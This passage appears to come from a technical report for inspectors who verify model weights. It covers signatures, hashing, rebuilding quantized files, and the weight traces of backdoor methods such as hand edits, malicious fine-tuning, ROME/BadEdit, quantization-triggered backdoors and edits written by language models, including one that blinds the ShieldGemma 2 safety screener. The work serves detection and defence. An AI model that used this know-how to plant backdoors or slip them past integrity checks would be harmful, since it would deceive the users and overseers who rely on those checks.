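The attacker could also supply an unmodified older release with its genuine signature. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that signature checks alone accept this, as well as a different model from the same signer. Kliukovkin proposes checking the signer, the signed model name and, where available, the version. That design leaves open how to make sure that a release is recent enough. An inspector who has the independent digests for the chosen revision would notice either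 substitution.

### How many models have signatures

Signatures used to be very rare on Hugging Face. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) examined 63,182 model repositories and found signed commits in 132 of them, or 0.21%. These were git signatures, which show who made a change to a repository, not OMS signatures. They were also hard to check independently because Hugging Face didn't make its users' public keys available, as *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) notes. The researchers had to rely on the "verified" labels on Hugging Face's website, which anyone in control of the site could have faked.

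NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing models. Since March 2025 it has signed all its own models in the NGC catalogue with OMS, and the catalogue marks signed models with a badge.

The status of OMS on Kaggle, Google's model hub, is less clear. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Kaggle beside NGC as a hub with OMS, but then describes the work there as an experiment and a prototype. In this design, the hub signs each model automatically during the upload, using the uploader's identity on the hub. Developers would have almost nothing to do, which could greatly help adoption. But the hub both confirms the uploader's identity and makes the signature, so users still have to trust the hub. A signature made at upload also would not reveal tampering between training and upload.

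More recent work suggests that signing is still far from routine. In July 2026, Kliukovkin wrote that model producers such as NVIDIA were adopting it, but that the systems that download and run models still left signatures to be checked by hand. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that releases on open model hubs are rarely signed in full. People often sign only some files, such as the weights, and treat templates and configuration as text they can edit later. Signing and verifying the whole release would have prevented the paper's attack, which exploited the unsigned files.

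Neither paper includes a count of signed models, so it isn't clear how much the 2023 figure has improved. An inspector checking a typical encoder on Hugging Face will probably find a commit identifier and the Hub's checksums, but no developer signature.

### The cost of hashing large models

Computing a digest requires reading every byte, which can be slow for the largest models. Kliukovkin timed this with files of 14 and 140 GB, about the size of language models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. Downloading the larger file took 37 minutes. Computing the SHA-256 digest during the download added no measurable time, because the processor could hash the data faster than it arrived. Rereading the file afterwards to compute the digest brought the total to 57 minutes, an increase of 53.4%. For the 14 GB file, the increase was only 7%, because much of the data was still in memory.

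These digest figures come from a single machine with a fairly slow disk. Kliukovkin didn't measure signature checks, which take about the same time whatever the size of the model.

Hashing speed also depends on the processor. According to the tool's PyPI page, verifying the 14 GB language model Falcon-7B took 1.8 seconds on a machine with 48 virtual processors and about two minutes on a machine with two. Each figure comes from a single run of an older version. Most image encoders are much smaller (one with 300 million parameters, stored at four bytes each, takes up 1.2 GB), so there is little reason to skip the check.

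### Checking when the model loads

A file that was correct when downloaded can change before the program uses it. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends verifying the file immediately after the download and, ideally, again just before loading the model into memory.

Kliukovkin's proposal for KServe, an open-source system for running models on servers, checks the files once, when the service starts. Another program with access to the same storage could alter them later. If only the model server restarts, it reuses the stored files without a new check. The proposal gives the model server read-only access, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

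On machines with graphics processors (GPUs), the main processor normally computes the digest before the weights move to the GPU. An attacker with enough access might alter the weights on the way, after the digest has been computed. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, propose computing the digests on the GPU itself. This is partly for speed, as they say that hashing a 100 GB model on the main processor can take several minutes. Protecting the check itself from tampering would need hardware features that they list as future work.

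The loading program also needs a rule for what to do when verification can't finish. Kliukovkin argues that it should refuse to start the model if the signature is missing, the verifier crashes or the servers it relies on are unreachable. Otherwise an attacker who controls the storage could get around the check by deleting the signature. The rule does let the same attacker keep the service from starting, but Kliukovkin considers this an acceptable tradeoff. The proposal also has a warning-only mode for organisations that are still introducing signatures, but it gives no protection against a tampered file.

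### A signed model can still have a backdoor

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key or identity approved particular bytes, not that the model is free of backdoors. Google (2025) recommends checking signatures whenever someone uploads a model, deploys it or uses it in further training, but adds that the guarantee assumes a trustworthy training infrastructure. If an attacker poisons the training data or edits the weights before the developer signs the model, the backdoored model still gets a valid signature.

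Signing earlier helps somewhat, because an insider could alter the model between the end of training and publication. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests signing at both points. Neither signature would reveal the working trigger that Huang and colleagues recovered from an OpenCLIP model, since the trigger was already there when training ended.

Developers can also sign statements about a model, such as its score on a test or a description of its training. The signature proves who made the statement but not that it is true. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) explain in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that the training description is especially hard to check because nobody can repeat the training and get exactly the same weights. A matching digest therefore doesn't show whether the described procedure produced the weights.

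Liu and Tsai note that someone who inserts a backdoor while quantizing a model can produce a signature as valid as an honest converter's. If users later discover the backdoor, the signature at least identifies who approved the file, and its digests let others check whether they have the same file.

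## Checking converted and quantized copies

A copy fails the digest check if it was converted to another format, stored at lower precision or quantized, even when the person who made it was honest.

The inspector can often still get an exact answer by making the same change to a trusted copy and comparing the results. The amount of work depends on what changed:

| Honest change | How to check the copy |
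|---|---|
| Metadata inside the file | Hash each tensor, and compare the metadata separately |
| File format | Match up the tensors, then hash each one |
| Precision, such as 32 bits to 16 | Round the trusted copy in the same way, then hash each tensor |
| Quantization | Repeat the quantization on the trusted copy, then hash each tensor |

The last check is possible because, as Cesarano and Monperrus note, converting a model usually gives identical outputs from identical inputs.

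### Hashing each tensor

Most of the tools and studies in this section concern GGUF, which stores a model's tensors and metadata in a single file. It is the format of llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models on ordinary computers. A companion tool, *llama-gguf-hash*, computes one digest for each tensor and another for all the tensor data together, then saves them in a manifest for later comparison. Each tensor's digest depends only on that tensor's values, so if the overall digest differs, the individual ones show which tensor changed. By default the tool uses a fast hash meant for catching accidental changes, so an inspector worried about tampering should choose its SHA-256 option.

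Tensors need to be compared by name, along with their shapes and number types. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) rebuilt several quantized language models and at first hashed their tensors in file order. Every rebuild looked different from the original, although the tensors were the same.

Checking an image encoder that has been moved between libraries takes more preparation. A script by the developer rwightman converts encoders from OpenCLIP's format to Hugging Face's. It splits one large attention tensor into three, renames most tensors and transposes two matrices (swaps their rows and columns). These steps change the digests but not the values. In the small layer from the first section, W is stored row by row as 0.5, −1.0, 0.1, 2.0, 0.5, 0.2. Transposing it changes the order to 0.5, 2.0, −1.0, 0.5, 0.1, 0.2, which has a different digest. The easiest solution is to run the conversion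 script on a trusted copy and compare its output with the suspect file, tensor by tensor.

The script ends by giving both models the same random input and checking that their outputs agree to within 0.0001. That is a good test for a botched conversion but a poor one for a backdoor, since random pixels are very unlikely to contain the trigger.

Some converters also leave out tensors that the new program doesn't need. For example, an encoder prepared for LLaVA may lack its last layer because LLaVA uses features from an earlier one. Running the same converter on the trusted copy accounts for these omissions too.

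To check a copy stored at lower precision, the inspector first rounds the trusted copy to the same format. The rounding rule is standard, so an untampered copy should match exactly. The weight 0.1, for example, is 3DCCCCCD as a 32-bit number and 2E66 in the most common 16-bit format, where its value is about 0.09998. The attacker's 6 would become 4600 and still stand out. There are two common 16-bit formats, so the inspector has to use the right one. If someone has converted a 16-bit file back to 32 bits, the inspector has to round the trusted copy to 16 bits and convert it back too, because converting back doesn't restore the lost digits.

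A converted file's metadata can differ from the original's even when the tensors match. In September 2026, ggufdoctor's developer surveyed the 400 most-downloaded GGUF repositories using the tool, which checks the templates language models use to format conversations. Of the 185 repositories that could be compared with their source models, 26 (14.1%) produced a different prompt from the source model's for at least one test conversation. Most of these differences affected requests involving external tools, and nothing suggests that they were malicious. The survey covered language models, but a GGUF file for an image encoder also contains metadata that can affect its output, including the constants for rescaling pixels and the choice of activation function.

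### Why quantization is hard to repeat

Quantization replaces each weight with a small whole number, called a code, and stores a shared scale for each block of weights. Multiplying a code by the scale gives an approximate weight. For example, the top row of W, (0.5, −1.0, 0.1), can be a block with 4-bit codes from −8 to 7. A scale of 0.125 gives the codes 4, −8 and 1, which stand for 0.5, −1.0 and 0.125. A scale of 0.14 gives 4, −7 and 1, which stand for 0.56, −0.98 and 0.14, so the first scale is more accurate. For many of its formats, llama.cpp searches for a good scale in roughly this way, block by block, and groups the blocks into superblocks of 256 weights.

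When two scales are almost equally good, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the search picks. Such differences can come from floating-point contraction, in which the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds once instead of twice. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51. Rounding the product first turns 1.5129 into 1.51 and gives 0, while merging the steps gives 0.0029. Whether the steps are merged depends on the processor and the compiler settings, not on the model.

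Liu and Tsai measured the effect by quantizing one language model on a computer with an x86 processor (common in PCs and servers) and on an Apple computer with an arm64 processor. With default settings, the outputs differed for three of the four quantization types they tried, but with contraction switched off, all four matched byte for byte. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose negligibly, from 10.744 to 10.750. A proposal to switch contraction off by default in llama.cpp was still open as of September 2026.

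### How many published files can be rebuilt

Re-derivation means repeating a quantization to check the result. It requires the full-precision weights, the quantization settings, any calibration data, and enough information about the software build to reproduce its rounding. Liu and Tsai asked how often publishers supply all of this.

They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and dropped two that contained no GGUF weights. For each of the other 198, they read the header of one representative file and checked whether the source weights and any calibration file were available, and whether the quantizer's version and build environment were recorded. They also searched all 198 model cards, the descriptions that accompany models, for the missing details.

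None of the 198 repositories recorded enough information to pass. This was partly inevitable, since GGUF has no standard field for the build environment. The model cards could have included these details, but only 19 listed the llama.cpp release, and none listed the compiler, processor type or contraction setting.

The sources were much easier to find. Both the full-precision weights and any calibration file were available for 148 repositories (74.7%). That count is generous because the weights of any base model named on the card qualify, and for a fine-tuned model those are the parent's weights, not its own. The count falls to 111 if the repository itself must contain a full-precision GGUF file.

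A score of zero reflects inadequate build records, but an inspector may still be able to rebuild the files by guessing the environment and trying a few builds. An exact match is equally valid if the environment was guessed. A failure is harder to interpret, because the file may be altered or the guess may be wrong.

### The trial on four repositories

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories, all by the same publisher. The models belonged to the Qwen family and had between 0.8 and 7 billion parameters. Each came in two versions, Q4_K_M (roughly 4 bits per weight) and Q8_0 (8 bits). The publisher had also released full-precision and calibration files and named the llama.cpp release. Using only this information, they matched one of the eight files.

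The first missing detail was the per-tensor recipe. Under a label like Q4_K_M, different tensors can use different quantization types, and this publisher had changed the standard mix for three of the four models. The quantized file's header lists the types, so the inspector can copy them. Relying on the header gives whoever made the file some control over how coarsely each tensor is rounded, but not over the values being rounded. The researchers rebuilt all 23 quantized versions of the smallest model on the x86 machine. All 23 matched with the correct recipe, and none matched with the standard one.

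The second was the contraction setting. In the two smallest models' 4-bit files, 193 of 335 tensors matched on the arm64 machine with the right recipe alone. The other 142 matched after contraction was also switched off. The x86 build of that release already left contraction off.

With both details supplied, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on x86 and five on arm64. Each of the two extra failures on arm64 was confined to one tensor, in which all-zero blocks used different codes for the same values. The file that failed on both machines came from an older release, which tailored its calculations to the processor it was compiled on. The researchers tried six configurations but did not find the publisher's.

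This result is promising, but the sample was favourable because the publisher disclosed more than most. The trial also started from the publisher's own full-precision files, so the quantized files would have matched even if the publisher had altered the originals. An inspector can rule this out only by starting from the developer's release. Liu and Tsai tried that extra step on one further model and reproduced the publisher's 16-bit file exactly from the developer's weights.

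Patodiya rebuilt five files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running language models locally, starting from the original weights. Four matched in all 434 tensors. The fifth matched in all 197 once Patodiya set 32 of them to an older type, because llama.cpp had since changed its standard recipe. None of the five had used calibration data, which made them easier to rebuild.

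Patodiya had picked these files because each solved none of 164 programming problems. The exact matches showed that the quantization itself, rather than damage or tampering, had ruined the models. For one model, adding calibration data at the same quantization level raised the score from 0 to between 106 and 113.

The fifth file also appeared in three other places on Hugging Face, under other names. Two of these copies were identical byte for byte, but the third was recognizable as a copy only by comparing tensors. An inspector looking for a second copy to compare against may therefore end up using a duplicate of the same file.

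Neither study rebuilt an image encoder. Encoders that ship beside a GGUF language model are often stored at 16 bits, and when they are, the inspector only has to repeat ordinary rounding. A quantized encoder made with llama.cpp should behave like the language models, since the same code does the rounding. Methods that quantize on a graphics processor, such as GPTQ and AWQ, may not be repeatable, and Liu and Tsai didn't test them.

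### Why the calibration file has to be supplied

A calibration file, called an importance matrix in llama.cpp, holds estimates of which weights matter most. To make one, the publisher runs the model on sample text and records how strongly different parts of it respond. The quantizer then prioritizes preserving the important weights.

An inspector may not be able to recreate this file exactly, even from the same model and text. Liu and Tsai regenerated it for the smallest Qwen model, using the text linked from the model's card. The new file had the right structure, but none of its 186 entries exactly matched those in the published file. The entries typically differed by only about 0.005%, but using the new file changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the quantized model.

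The publisher therefore has to supply the exact calibration file and include its digest in the record of how the quantized model was made. Without the digest, an inspector whose rebuild didn't match the published model couldn't tell whether the model was wrong or the calibration file was a different version. The digest identifies the file but doesn't show that it is harmless. A dishonest converter could choose calibration data to suit an attack, and the rebuild would still match.

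### Why a signature on the quantized file is not enough

A converter's signature on a quantized file is not linked to the developer's signature on the original weights, so both can be valid even if the converter added a backdoor. A digest of the quantized file doesn't link it to the original weights either. *Caleta* (Fisa, 2026) describes a tool that checks a GGUF file's size and SHA-256 digest before running it and labels a successful result "integrity_only". This result does not establish whether the file came from the published model.

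Liu and Tsai propose that the converter sign a list of everything that went into the quantization: the digest of the source weights, the recipe, the calibration file, the build environment and the non-weight parts such as the tokenizer. Anyone could then repeat the quantization and compare the results. Most users wouldn't have to, because independent rebuilders could post their results in a public log. None of the signing and provenance standards that Liu and Tsai examined requires all of these details.

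A simpler option is to avoid third-party conversions and use the developer's own, which some developers publish. For example, IBM's *gguf* repository contains an automated process that publishes conversions of the company's Granite models. An inspector can check such a file against the developer's digest like any other release, but must still trust the developer's conversion process.

### Allowing for small differences

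If the exact build can't be recovered, a checker could instead accept a rebuild that closely matches the copy. Liu and Tsai tested how much tampering this would miss, using a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

Each weight difference was measured relative to the standard deviation of the weights in its tensor. Differences between two untampered builds were mostly tiny, with a median of 0.014. Changing a 4-bit code by one step usually made a much larger difference, with a median of about 0.27. The check therefore counted the weights that differed by more than 0.1.

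Untampered files also had some of these. In five pairs of untampered builds, the share ranged from 0.018% to 0.19% of the weights, so an inspector who doesn't know which build the publisher used has to tolerate up to 0.19%. With that threshold, the test caught every file in which at least 0.2% of the weights had been changed at random places. Smaller changes could escape detection, which leaves room to alter about two million of this model's 4-bit weights. An inspector who knows which two builds are involved can use a stricter threshold, which reduces that number to about 200,000.

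Counting changes misses an attacker who makes only a few large ones, so the researchers also measured the largest single difference. It never exceeded 2.36 in the untampered files. Moving one code as far as possible produced a difference of at least 2.40, which was just enough to detect.

Real attackers have no reason to scatter their changes at random. With edits limited to weights where one step made little difference, about 4.7 million fitted below all the thresholds. These were the edits least likely to matter, so this gap may be less serious than it sounds. A targeted edit that changed only the stored vector for one word was more worrying. Every change stayed within the 0.1 limit, and the affected weights raised the overall count by about one in a million. But the edit changed the model's next-word prediction in two of three tests, including one where the model completed "the opposite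 of hot is" with "hot".

That edit relied on the direct link between a word's vector and a language model's output. An image encoder has no such table of words, so the result doesn't directly apply to it. The result is still a good reason not to treat a near match as a pass, because a small total difference doesn't prove that the file is untampered. The inspector can try more builds or examine the differences that rounding doesn't explain.

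### Spot checks

For a very large model, an inspector might prefer to rebuild a random sample of blocks. Suppose a file has a million blocks and an attacker has altered 1,000 of them. A randomly chosen block is unaltered with probability 0.999, so the chance of missing the tampering in k checks is about 0.999ᵏ. To have a 95% chance of hitting at least one altered block, the inspector needs

0.999ᵏ ≤ 0.05, so k ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.

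About 3,000 checks are enough, or 0.3% of the file. The number rises quickly when there is less to find:

| Altered blocks in a million | Random checks for a 95% chance of hitting one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 100 | about 30,000 |
| 10 | about 259,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

The word vector in the targeted edit has 1,536 weights, which fit in six blocks of 256. The inspector would have to check at least 39% of the model to have a 95% chance of including one of those blocks.

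To spot-check a copy, the inspector still needs the right recipe, build and calibration file, because each sampled block has to be rebuilt exactly. The inspector also has to confirm that the source weights are the published ones, and checking them against an ordinary file digest means reading the whole file. Liu and Tsai prefer a full rebuild wherever possible. Sampling has little benefit for an image encoder with a few hundred million parameters.

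### When the source itself is malicious

An exact rebuild shows that a quantized file came from particular source weights. The rebuild will match even if those weights contain a backdoor, which may well carry over to the quantized copy.

The source can even be harmless until someone quantizes it. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) trained language models that appeared benign at full precision but misbehaved after ordinary GGUF quantization. Quantization changes each weight slightly, and the attack used these changes to hide a second behaviour. The researchers tested the attack on three models and nine GGUF types. For insecure code generation, *Mind the Gap* reports a difference of 88.7 percentage points between the full-precision and quantized versions. Liu and Tsai briefly tried the attack's public code on a smaller model and couldn't get it to work, so the attack may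 take some skill to reproduce. They also cite earlier attacks of this kind that caused targeted misclassification, which suggests that the risk isn't confined to language models.

In these attacks, the converter works correctly, and signatures, tensor digests and exact rebuilds all correctly confirm where the file came from. Testing the full-precision model could also miss the backdoor. If users will run a quantized encoder, the inspector should examine that version, even if an exact rebuild has already shown that it came from the original.

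## What different kinds of weight edit change

If a file fails the digest check and no rebuild reproduces it, an inspector who has a trusted copy can subtract that copy from the suspect file, tensor by tensor, to get the weight difference. Different kinds of tampering change different numbers of entries, by different amounts, and the changes may or may not follow a simple pattern. Rank measures how simple the pattern is. It is the smallest number of rows from which all the rows of the difference can be built by scaling and adding.

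In the small layer from the first section, changing 0.1 to 6 gives a difference with a single nonzero entry, 5.9, and a rank of one. Adding (0.01, −0.02, 0.03) to the top row of W and twice as much to the bottom row changes all six entries, but the rank is still one because the second row of changes is a multiple of the first. Adding 0.1 to the first entry of the top row and to the second entry of the bottom row changes only two entries, yet the rank is two, the highest possible for a matrix with two rows. The number of changed entries is therefore a poor guide to the rank. In a real network, where a matrix can have thousands of rows, a rank of one or ten is very low.

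### Hand edits

The hand edits by Hong and colleagues change a small part of each layer, and they have success rates of at least 96% on four datasets (handwritten digits, house numbers, everyday objects and faces). They enlarge the incoming weights of about 3 to 10% of the neurons, flip the signs of some of those weights, and shift the neurons' biases. Each neuron corresponds to one row of W and one entry of b. In convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights called filters across the image, the edits also overwrite parts of a few filters, typically one to three in the first layer. In the last layer, they increase the weights leading to the attacker's chosen class.

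The paper doesn't report how many entries changed or the rank of the change. But if all the changes in a matrix fall in a few rows, the rank of the change can't exceed the number of those rows. In the paper's house-number classifier, which has a layer of 256 neurons, the rank would be at most about 26.

The edited weights never exceed the largest weight already in their layer, so they don't stand out as the 6 does. In the small layer, the largest weight is 2.0. If the attacker raises the 0.1 to 2.0, the output for the input (1, 2, 1) becomes (0.8, 2.7), and the second output is still larger. So an attacker who stays within the normal range usually has to combine many moderate changes.

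The researchers plotted the weights of a clean, a poisoned and a hand-edited version of the house-number classifier, layer by layer. They chose this model because hand-editing had changed a larger share of its parameters than of any other model's. All three had nearly the same bell-shaped distribution, and the researchers concluded that even a defender who knew the clean model's distribution would struggle to tell them apart. However, a distribution shows only how common each value is, not where it is stored, so a defender who had the clean weights themselves could still find every change by subtracting them entry by entry.

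Two other tests suggest that the changes are neither tiny nor extreme. Adding random noise until the model lost 5% of its accuracy left the attack success rate at 98% or more. Cutting off the largest weights until accuracy fell by the same amount left the success rate at 86% or more.

Hong and colleagues' backdoors also survived five passes of fine-tuning, which lowered their success rate by at most about 11 percentage points. The hand edit that Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested disappeared after one pass. This may be because they fine-tuned on another country's traffic signs, while Hong and colleagues kept the original task and had set some biases specifically to protect the edit.

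### Malicious fine-tuning of an encoder

An attacker can also continue training a clean encoder with a harmful objective. Jia and colleagues did this with OpenAI's CLIP image encoder, then built both trained and sentence-based classifiers on the altered encoder. The table gives the results in percent. The baseline is the trigger's effect on a classifier built on the original encoder.

| Task | Classifier | Clean accuracy, original encoder | Clean accuracy, altered encoder | Trigger on original encoder | Attack success rate |
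|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Trained | 82.36 | 82.14 | 5.37 | 99.33 |
| Everyday objects | Trained | 97.09 | 96.69 | 10.00 | 99.81 |
| House numbers | Trained | 70.60 | 70.27 | 20.79 | 99.99 |
| Traffic signs | Sentences | 29.83 | 29.84 | 1.96 | 99.82 |
| Everyday objects | Sentences | 94.60 | 92.80 | 10.08 | 99.96 |
| House numbers | Sentences | 11.73 | 11.16 | 53.55 | 100.00 |

The last row is weak evidence because that classifier was barely better than guessing among ten digits and already favoured the target. In the other rows, the backdoor is clear and clean accuracy falls by at most 1.8 percentage points.

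The paper doesn't report how many weights changed, how far they moved or the rank of the difference. Training of this kind normally changes nearly every weight it can adjust. For CLIP, the total change is hard to guess because each training step was very small but there were hundreds of thousands of them. The researchers kept the parameters of the batch normalisation layers fixed, so in encoders that have such layers, at least γ and β would match a trusted copy exactly. Finding that these match while other weights differ is weak evidence of tampering, because people often freeze these layers in honest fine-tuning too.

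### Why the backdoor reaches classifiers trained on clean data

The altered encoder outputs feature vectors rather than labels. The attack trained it to move the vector of any picture with the trigger towards that of a reference picture, such as one of a truck. The training also kept the vectors of the reference picture and of ordinary pictures close to their original values, so clean accuracy barely changed.

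Suppose an altered encoder outputs two numbers for each clean picture, near (0.9, 0.1) for trucks and near (0.1, 0.9) for birds. A user trains a classifier on these outputs, and it learns to predict "truck" when the first number is larger. If the encoder maps a picture of a bird with the trigger to (0.9, 0.1), the classifier predicts "truck", even though its rule is correct for clean pictures and its own weights contain no backdoor. Retraining the classifier won't help as long as pictures of trucks still produce vectors near (0.9, 0.1).

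The attacker controls the vector but not how a later classifier will label it. Jia and colleagues tried three truck pictures separately as references. With one, the attack succeeded 99.73% of the time, but with the others only 11.64% and 0.23%, because the classifier didn't label those two pictures as trucks. Using all three together gave a success rate of 99.24%.

An inspector who examines only the finished classifier may therefore miss the problem. Neural Cleanse, a method that searches for triggers by running a model, gave the three backdoored classifiers scores of 1.94, 1.34 and 1.25, all below its alarm threshold of 2. The first score was close to the threshold, so these results don't show that the method always fails.

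*BackdoorIDS* shows that a trigger can control the vector almost completely. As more of a triggered picture was covered, the vector hardly changed while the trigger remained active, then jumped once enough of the trigger was hidden, whereas the vector for a clean picture changed gradually.

Later attacks on encoders have mostly tried to make the trigger and the resulting feature vectors harder to notice. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) lists triggers hidden in an image's frequencies and an attack that keeps the overall distribution of feature vectors close to normal. These changes make an attack harder to detect from the encoder's inputs and outputs, but they don't in themselves make the weights look more normal.

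Users who fine-tune an encoder instead of freezing it aren't necessarily safer. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) presents a backdoor for pretrained vision encoders that fine-tuning activates.

### Closed-form edits

Some edits use a formula to compute the new weights directly, without retraining the model. The best-known example is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to change facts in language models, not to plant backdoors. This kind of edit produced PoisonGPT's false answer about the Moon landing.

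ROME treats one matrix as a memory. The matrix belongs to a feed-forward block, a pair of layers that processes each word separately, and it is the second of the block's two matrices. An input vector k, the key, stands for a subject such as the Space Needle. The output Wk, the value, carries what the model associates with it. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the method finds a new value v and changes the matrix so that k now produces v:

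W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here C summarises the inputs the matrix normally receives, and using it helps limit damage to other memories. The edit adds a column, Λ, multiplied by a row, (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, so every row of the difference is a multiple of (C⁻¹k)ᵀ and the rank is exactly one.

In the small layer, k = (0, 0, 1) gives Wk = (0.1, 0.2). Suppose the new value should be (6, 0.2). If the three inputs are unrelated and equally strong, C makes no difference, and the formula adds 5.9 to the top right entry and changes nothing else. In a real model, inputs are correlated, so the row has nonzero numbers almost everywhere and the edit, though still rank one, can change nearly every entry of the matrix.

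Meng and colleagues tested edits to 10,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the model gave the edited answer 99.8% of the time.

*BadEdit* (Li, Li et al., 2024) adapts this approach to backdoors. It uses several keys instead of one because the trigger word's internal representation differs from sentence to sentence. The method needs only 15 example texts, each in a clean and a triggered version, and changes the same kind of matrix in a few consecutive layers. The paper reports success rates of up to 100% with little effect on normal performance, even after users fine-tuned the model.

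For comparison, poisoning GPT-2 XL by ordinary fine-tuning with 67,349 examples produced a backdoor that worked 99.37% of the time, but the model's score on an unrelated question-answering task fell by 29%. With 15 examples, the backdoor worked 73.65% of the time, and the score still fell by about 25%.

The BadEdit formula limits the rank of the difference between the edited and original weight matrices, though the paper doesn't report that rank. Each example adds at most one to the rank, so 15 clean and 15 triggered texts, used once each, give at most 30. In GPT-2 XL, the rank of such a matrix can be as high as 1,600. An inspector with a trusted copy of the original weights can measure the rank of the difference directly.

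Neither method was tested on image encoders. Many modern image encoders have the same kind of feed-forward block, so a similar edit would probably leave a similar trace.

*Backdoor in Seconds* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) attacks image encoders by inserting a new component, called a codebook, between the encoder and the rest of the model. The paper describes this as model editing, but it isn't a parameter-only edit. If the codebook detects the trigger at a stored location, it replaces the whole image's feature vector with the attacker's. Other codebook entries improve results on unfamiliar kinds of images, which gives the attacker an excuse for including the codebook.

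The attack had a 100% success rate on a vision transformer and two CLIP models, and lowered clean accuracy by at most about two percentage points. Subtracting the original weights might show nothing because the backdoor is in the added component, so the architecture check is the right defence here.

### Edits written by language models

Until recently, editing weights directly took considerable expertise. In 2026, researchers showed that general-purpose language models can do it when given a network's weights and a description of the desired behaviour. This matters to inspectors because many more people can now make very small, targeted edits.

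In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) asked five language models to insert backdoors into three networks by editing their weights. The language models had no task data and couldn't run the network while editing it. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three, each time with an attack success rate of 100%. In a small digit classifier, it changed six parameters and left clean accuracy at 94.99%. In ResNet-18, an image classifier, it changed 83,407 parameters (0.75%), and clean accuracy fell from 91.96% to 90.53%. In three versions of a Qwen language model with 494 million parameters, it changed between 0.02% and 0.11% of the parameters.

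A smaller edit isn't necessarily harder to detect. All five editors succeeded on the digit classifier with identical clean accuracy, although one changed 8,475 parameters instead of six. On ResNet-18, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made the smallest successful edit, changing 29,769 parameters, but clean accuracy dropped to 69.47%, so an ordinary accuracy test would have caught it.

*TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude models to edit five vision-language models. Unlike the editors in the other study, the Claude models could run the model they were editing on sample images. The successful edits changed between 0.0003% and 0.023% of the weights, and scores on clean images stayed within 0.02 of the original on a scale from 0 to 1.

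Feature extractors such as vision encoders are vulnerable to sparse direct edits as well as to malicious fine-tuning. In one of these edits, Claude Mythos 5.2 edited only the vision encoder of ShieldGemma 2, a model that screens images for unsafe content. When the trigger was present, the encoder produced the features of a blank grey image, which the language model correctly judged to be safe. The edit changed 13,829 of 4.3 billion weights and worked at least 98% of the time.

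In the paper, an AI agent that inspected the edited weights found unusually large values and low-rank disturbances in a few layers, while neighbouring layers looked smooth. In some models, changed weights near the output also aligned with the word the attacker wanted, such as "Safe". The paper doesn't give the size or rank of the changes.

Quantization also suggests that some of the changes were large. At 8 bits, both edited versions of QwenGuard, another image-screening model, gave malformed answers to nearly all clean images, while the unedited model still worked. This is plausibly because a very large weight forces a coarse scale on the weights quantized with it. In the small layer, a scale of 0.125 stored the 0.5 in the top row exactly. If that row also contains the 6, the 4-bit scale has to be about 0.86, and the 0.5 is rounded to 0.86.

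### How ordinary changes compare

Honest developers also change weights when they fine-tune a model. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the Qwen model on clean news articles, which raised its accuracy from 72.70% to 94.79% and changed more than 99.99% of its parameters. Fine-tuning it further on poisoned articles changed 99.84% of the parameters. The share of parameters changed clearly distinguishes training from direct editing, but not honest training from malicious training.

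In the same comparison with LoRA adapters, the clean version changed 69% of the parameters and the poisoned version 97%. This gap isn't a reliable warning sign, because it may depend on which layers the training covered. Merging an adapter's thin matrices into the weights produces a low-rank difference by design, so low rank alone doesn't indicate tampering. A low-rank change in just one or two layers would be more unusual, since adapters normally cover matrices throughout the network.

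Pruning removes weights that seem unimportant, usually by setting them to zero. Its most obvious trace is a large number of exact zeros, which are rare in a trained network. Where a weight has become zero, the difference between the edited and original weights is the original weight with its sign reversed. The most common method removes the smallest weights, so each change is small, and because the zeros are scattered, the difference usually has high rank. Pruning that removes whole neurons sets entire rows to zero and can produce a low-rank difference. Deleting the rows instead changes the tensor shapes, which the architecture check will detect.

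Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. When two models from the same base are averaged, the merged model's difference from that base is the average of their differences. This combined difference usually affects nearly every weight, and it has low rank only if both models' differences did. An inspector who has both of the merged models can repeat the averaging and check the result exactly.

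The table lists these changes alongside the attacks. "Not reported" means the paper gives no measurement, and any text after it follows from how the method works.

| Kind of change | Tensors affected | Entries changed | Size of change | Rank of the difference | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand edits, Hong and colleagues | Some filters, plus weights and biases of 3–10% of neurons per layer | Not reported | Edited weights stay within the layer's normal range | Not reported; limited by the number of edited neurons | Down by up to about 3 points |
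| Malicious fine-tuning of CLIP, Jia and colleagues | Image encoder | Not reported; probably nearly all | Not reported | Not reported | Between 0.01 points up and 1.8 down |
| ROME, Meng and colleagues | One matrix in one layer | Not reported; up to the whole matrix | Not reported | 1 | Other facts mostly preserved |
| BadEdit, Li and colleagues | One matrix in each of a few consecutive layers | Not reported; up to the whole of each matrix | Not reported | Not reported; limited by the number of examples | Little change |
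| Edits by GPT-6 Astra, Wang and colleagues | Varies with the network | From six parameters to 0.75% | Not reported | Not reported | Between 0.7 points up and 1.4 down |
| Edits by Claude, Dabholkar and colleagues | A few layers, in one case in the vision encoder | 0.0003–0.023% | Some unusually large; no figures | Low in places; no figures | Within 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1 |
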